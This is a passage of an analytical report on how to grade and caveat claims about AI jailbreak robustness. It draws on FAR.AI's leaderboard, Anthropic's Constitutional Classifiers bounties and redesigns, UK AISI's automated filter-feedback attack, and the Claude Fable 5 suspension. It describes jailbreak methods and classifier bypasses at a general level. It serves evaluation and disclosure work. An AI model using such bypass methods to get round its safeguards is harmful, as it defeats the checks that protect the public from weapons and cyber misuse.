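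The judge also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, which makes models look safer than they are. If that rate applied evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 successes, so at that rate an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The judge did recognise ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, so it must miss less than a third of the successes for some attacks. Still, its misses weaken the evidence from finding no universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The problem may be smaller for the strongest models. People also read 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks after a second review.

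The failures FAR.AI found may be less serious than they look, because it didn't directly check whether the dangerous answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Developers also disagree about severity. Gleave describes reporting a universal jailbreak that one company considered outside its plans, while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the Minimal Standard a requirement when they buy AI systems. Failing the standard is a reason to reject a model, but a model that passes would still need an adaptive test before anyone relied on it where a jailbreak could cause serious harm.

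### The claims that the results support

The table's middle column gives the claim that each leaderboard result supports, and the last column gives a stronger claim that readers might wrongly infer.

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 failed | In the week of 13 July 2026, someone with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak in at least one domain for about $58 on average. | Its answers would enable a beginner to build a weapon. |
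| Gemini 3.1 Pro failed | In the week of 29 June 2026, the same search would have cost about $278 on average. | Later versions of Gemini are equally weak. |
| Neither failed in biology | None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on either model. | Their biology safeguards are robust. |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed | In the week of 13 July 2026, none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak in any of the five domains. | Skilled attackers can't jailbreak them. |

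All the supported claims would be graded "measured on known attacks", since the grade describes the test. But the claims that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have weaknesses don't depend on an adaptive test. They still need the version caveat, and their costs apply only to this search method.

Developers can apply the same wording to their own results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, "even under adversarial attack". For the jailbreak test, the company used an internal set of single-turn templates. With the caveats added, the claim might read:

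> In [dates], Grok 4.20 refused almost all of our harmful test requests in chat mode, including when we put them into [number] fixed, single-message jailbreak templates. This test did not include attackers who know our safeguards or revise their attacks. They may succeed more often, so the refusal rate is an upper bound on the model's security.

The claim doesn't compare models, so it doesn't need the ranking caveat. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to attack. If they revised their attacks in response to its answers, xAI could publish that result separately, along with the hours they spent and their success rate.

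### When the caveats do not apply

A developer can avoid most of the caveats by making a narrower claim. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that the deployed model refuses the large majority of clearly harmful cyber requests. FAR.AI's baseline test supports this for plainly worded requests. Timm and colleagues sent 72 harmful cyber requests ten times each without a jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on only three of them. However, universal jailbreaks for cyber requests also worked on the model, so the claim is false for people who use them. If xAI limited the claim to plainly worded requests, it wouldn't need a caveat about adaptive attackers.

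The caveats are also unnecessary when nobody is trying to make the system fail. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, and gives a model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. Only the first score needs the caveats, because people with harmless questions have no reason to search for wording that the model will refuse. Gleave ran into this second kind of failure in ordinary use when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

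These caveats apply to the drop in scores under jailbreaks in MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 Whitepaper*, but not to the baseline safety grade, which covers ordinary use. Claims about ordinary use still need a version and a date, and they should describe the cases that testers tried.

### Objections to standing caveats

If every claim carries the same five caveats, readers will learn to skip them, and they are right to skip general warnings such as "no system is perfectly secure". The recommended wording reduces the risk that readers will skip useful caveats by requiring facts that differ from one result to the next, such as the number of attacks and the dates. A caveat that a company could paste unchanged under a competitor's result isn't specific enough. Each caveat also has a test that removes or renews it, so readers can see whether a developer has done more testing since its last release.

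Caveats also tend to be dropped when results are summarized. Timm and colleagues explain the limits of their test at length, but the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". In FAR.AI's baseline test, the judge found that GPT-5.6 Sol had given harmful help with one plainly worded cyber request. The judge may have been wrong, and this doesn't affect the finding that there were no universal jailbreaks, but "did not fail once" is still broader than the evidence. A developer with room for only a short caveat should put it next to the result, as in "no universal jailbreaks found with fixed attacks, July 2026".

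Caveats limit a claim without lowering its grade. This answers the other objection, that caveats penalise openness because a company that publishes nothing has no result to qualify. A result from fixed attacks is still graded "measured on known attacks", while a bare statement that a model is safe is graded "speculative", however confident. Customers and regulators should treat a safeguard with no published result as untested, so that a company can't get a better grade by publishing nothing than by publishing a qualified result.

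That doesn't remove the penalty completely, because bad results attract attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies have an incentive to play down the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, and that confidentiality agreements can keep those findings from the public. A developer that publishes its own failures may therefore look worse than a less secure competitor that doesn't. The problem is worse because, as GovAI notes, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

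Outside tests like FAR.AI's help because they don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. All four companies faced the same attacks and the same rule for success, so the same caveats apply to each.

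## Raising, lowering and withdrawing a grade

A caveat marks a test that a developer hasn't run. When somebody runs it, the grade may go up, or the claim may prove false. A grade can also go out of date while the developer does nothing, because attackers improve or customers move to a new version. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against universal jailbreaks, have been through nearly all of these changes since early 2025.

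### What raises a grade

Each step up the working scale requires a different kind of evidence, so a larger amount of the old kind is never enough.

| Step up | Evidence needed | Rough cost | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative to argued | A written argument whose assumptions others can check | Days of staff time | A more confident statement, or a result for another product |
| Argued to measured on known attacks | Fixed attacks on a named version | A few thousand dollars | A percentage without a version or a success rule |
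| Known attacks to held-out adaptive attack | Skilled people revising unseen attacks against the frozen version | Hundreds of hours, or tens of thousands of dollars | More prompts of the same kind, or a retest on attacks from the training data |
| Held-out adaptive attack to independently confirmed | A compatible result from a second team with its own attacks | At least as much again, plus time to arrange access | A rerun of the first team's attacks, or praise without results |

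The costs are only a guide. FAR.AI's random search of 1,000 combinations on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 and found 63 jailbreaks, or about $58 each. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for a public challenge that drew about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour before staff and computing costs. Experts who charge by the hour would cost several times more.

Only genuine attacks should count as effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because others might have been using the programme for purposes other than attacking the model. A developer who reports every query in a bounty programme may be counting ordinary use as attack effort.

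### What lowers a grade or ends a claim

If a working jailbreak shows that a claim is false, the developer should withdraw the claim. The grade goes down when a new version comes out or the claim gets old, because there is then less evidence for the claim, even though neither change makes it false.

| Event | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Somebody reproduces a jailbreak that the claim rules out | The developer withdraws it and writes a narrower one |
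| The model, filter, settings or product changes | The old version keeps its grade, and the claim about the new version starts at "argued" |
| The defence team saw the test attacks beforehand | The grade drops to "measured on known attacks" |
| Stronger attackers appear | The grade holds for attackers like those in the test, and a claim about stronger ones drops to "argued" or lower |
| The result gets old | The dated claim keeps its grade, and a claim about today drops to "argued" |

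A claim about the present, such as "Our model resists universal jailbreaks", needs recent evidence, unlike a dated claim such as "Nobody found a universal jailbreak in March", which can stay true. Nobody has measured how quickly such evidence becomes outdated, so any expiry date is a convention. Six months seems a reasonable maximum for a product that hasn't changed, and most products will change sooner. Davies reports that some models became much harder to break within six months, so an old result can also be unfair to a developer.

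A grader should review a safety claim when someone reports a jailbreak, but shouldn't reject the claim until someone else reproduces the result. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as proof of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Neither the screenshots nor Anthropic's denial is enough to settle the dispute, so a grader can mark the claim as disputed until an outsider has tried the technique.

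### Constitutional Classifiers since 2025

Constitutional Classifiers are models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that it generates from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. This section follows the claim that skilled people working a few thousand hours in total won't find a universal jailbreak for questions about weapons of mass destruction.

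The first evidence was strong. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. They could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. For the prototype, the claim was therefore measured under held-out adaptive attack. Willison found the goal disappointing because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

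The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with the new version. The prompts used known attacks. The claim about skilled people dropped to "argued" because the bounty had tested the prototype.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers. Over a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four people got through all eight questions, but none did so until the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

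The claim was now false. A narrower one could replace it, such as that one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak in a week. Anthropic points out that an automated grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could have responded to attacks. These are fair reasons to think real attackers would need longer, but the original claim is still false.

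The original design did worse in later tests, which led to three redesigns. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
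| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Attackers reported that the four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions on the original design took an average of 27 hours to find. This average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it describes only the most successful attempts.

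In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The claim therefore held against bounty participants but not against these stronger attackers, though someone who read only the row might have graded the system "measured under held-out adaptive attack".

The production system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it substantially more robust, but the jailbreak counts are too small to establish this. If it had been no better than the system in the third row, testers should have found about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none almost half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations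 treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic had also changed four of the eight questions and the rewards before the last two tests. Across all three redesigns, testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that redesigning the classifiers helped.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how "universal" is defined. The paper first describes universal jailbreaks as ones that work on a majority of questions, but its result for the production system is that none worked on all eight. The one remaining high-risk jailbreak worked on at least six, so it seems to count as universal under the first definition.

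In February 2026 UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a universal jailbreak found by an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the filter blocked each input. Answers to unseen questions about biological misuse were scored on how many key technical details they contained. The average score rose from 0% before the attack to 25.5% after it, and to 68% when the testers added basic prompting. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

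The $330 doesn't include months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI notes that the classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. A claim limited to such attackers can therefore keep its grade, but a claim that covers expert teams must be withdrawn. The announcement doesn't specify which version of the classifiers UK AISI attacked, so we can't tell whether the production system would have done better.

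### Why a fix does not restore the old grade

Anthropic and OpenAI both developed measures against the attack method, which also defeated OpenAI's filter for GPT-5. But the old grade was based on attacks on the system before it was fixed, and a test showing that the fix stops the reported attack is evidence only about a known attack.

The classifiers' history shows how little that can establish. Anthropic designed the single filter to stop two classes of attack, one that splits a request into harmless-looking pieces and one that disguises the answer. It seems to have helped, but people who tried new attacks on it found two more high-risk jailbreaks. A fix can also introduce a new weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

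After a fix, a claim about attackers who adapt should be graded "argued" until people have tried fresh attacks on the new version. If attackers with the same skill and budget as before fail, the claim can regain its old grade, with a new date.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a broader set of classifiers. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. CyberScoop noted that the announcement didn't specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

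Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no details and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It objected that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all releases of advanced models if the same standard applied to everyone.

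The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

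Neither the order nor its removal was a test result, so neither should have changed a grade by itself. On 12 June a grader could only have marked the claims as under review. The grades should have depended on Amazon's report, once Anthropic had confirmed it, and on the new classifier that followed.

| Claim | Highest grade it can have | Safeguards it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Measured under held-out adaptive attack | Those at launch |
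| Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Measured on known attacks | Those at launch |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time | Measured on known attacks | Those from July |
| Researchers at CAISI agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Argued, because Anthropic gives no attacks, hours or success rates | Both |

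The launch claim about universal jailbreaks was still true, since Amazon's technique was narrow, but it no longer described the product. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks in mid-July gave some fresh evidence about the new safeguards, but only for known attacks.

Anthropic kept changing the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company later narrowed the biology classifier so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests. In September, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1 would help users find software vulnerabilities, though not exploit them. Some behaviour that counted as a jailbreak in June was therefore permitted by autumn, so a lower count of jailbreaks wouldn't mean that the filters had become harder to beat.

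Outside checks also need to be repeated for each version. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. UK AISI's work on the earlier models remains good evidence about those models, but it can't confirm a claim about 5.1.

### How severity sets the size of the downgrade

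The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, and no shared scale existed for deciding that. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
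- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (no severity) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the sum understates the risk, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

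Anthropic designed the scale to guide how quickly developers respond. It could also guide how far a downgrade should spread, as in the table below, which isn't part of Anthropic's draft.

| Severity | Change to the developer's claims |
|---|---|
| CJS-0, none | Correct any claim that ruled the behaviour out, and leave the rest |
| CJS-1, low | Also name the exception beside related claims |
| CJS-2, medium | Withdraw claims about the affected kind of task until a retest |
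| CJS-3, high | Withdraw claims of robustness for the whole domain |
| CJS-4, critical | Also review claims in other domains that rely on the same safeguard |

Even a CJS-0 jailbreak can make a claim false, because the scale measures danger, not how badly the safeguard failed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the model's behaviour would be the same, but the jailbreak would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

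Amazon's finding would presumably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic described it as routine defensive work, but its later account of the classifiers lists exploit development among the high-risk uses they should block. A claim that the classifiers always block exploit development would therefore have been false, even though the lapse gave attackers nothing new.

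An attack's severity can change too. UK AISI's attack took months to develop, and UK AISI withheld some details and all of the code, so the attack would score very low for discoverability on the cyber scale. If working code leaked, the score would rise and less skilled attackers could use the method. A grader would then have to lower the grades of claims about those attackers as well, even though the safeguard had not changed.

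### Disclosure of jailbreaks

A grade can go down only if the grader hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers reporting jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing such an agreement and can publish once the timing is settled.

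Other companies are harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, with evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a technique.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the effect on grading doesn't depend on their view of the companies' motives. If researchers can't report a jailbreak or can't discuss it afterwards, the absence of public reports is very weak evidence that none exists. A developer who cites that absence should also explain how outsiders can report jailbreaks and whether they may publish them.

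They propose that confidentiality agreements cover the prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers would publish their criteria for severity, and an independent expert would hear appeals. Eventually, an outside clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

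A grader would need only the version, class of attack, effort, severity and date of any fix. None of these would help an attacker much. UK AISI published roughly this much about its own attack, after sharing the results with both companies.

### When the grade becomes the target

If customers or regulators require a certain grade, developers will look for the easiest way to get it. A developer could hire weak attackers for a few hours, or choose a success rule that attackers are unlikely to meet. Under the rule that a universal jailbreak must get answers to all eight questions, a filter that reliably blocked one question would pass, even if attackers got full answers to the other seven.

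Honest developers can drift in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, in which a safeguard improves on the test but not against new attacks. For one comparison, they used attacks only from people whose work had never entered the training data, which is good practice. But they also chose the weights for pairs of classifiers that worked best on those same attacks. Equal weights did nearly as well for their best pair, so the effect there was probably small, but a fresh set of attacks would have avoided the problem.

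Changing the test makes it harder for developers to tailor a defence to it. When Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions, it gave the old ones to participants for practice, so the change also helped the attackers. It also helps if somebody other than the developer picks the attackers and holds back some families of attack. Testers should publish partial successes too, because these would expose a defence that blocks only the last question and fails on the other seven.

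A customer who asks for "measured under held-out adaptive attack" should also specify a minimum number of hours, the attackers' experience and the success rule. Otherwise an afternoon's work by one junior tester could earn the grade.
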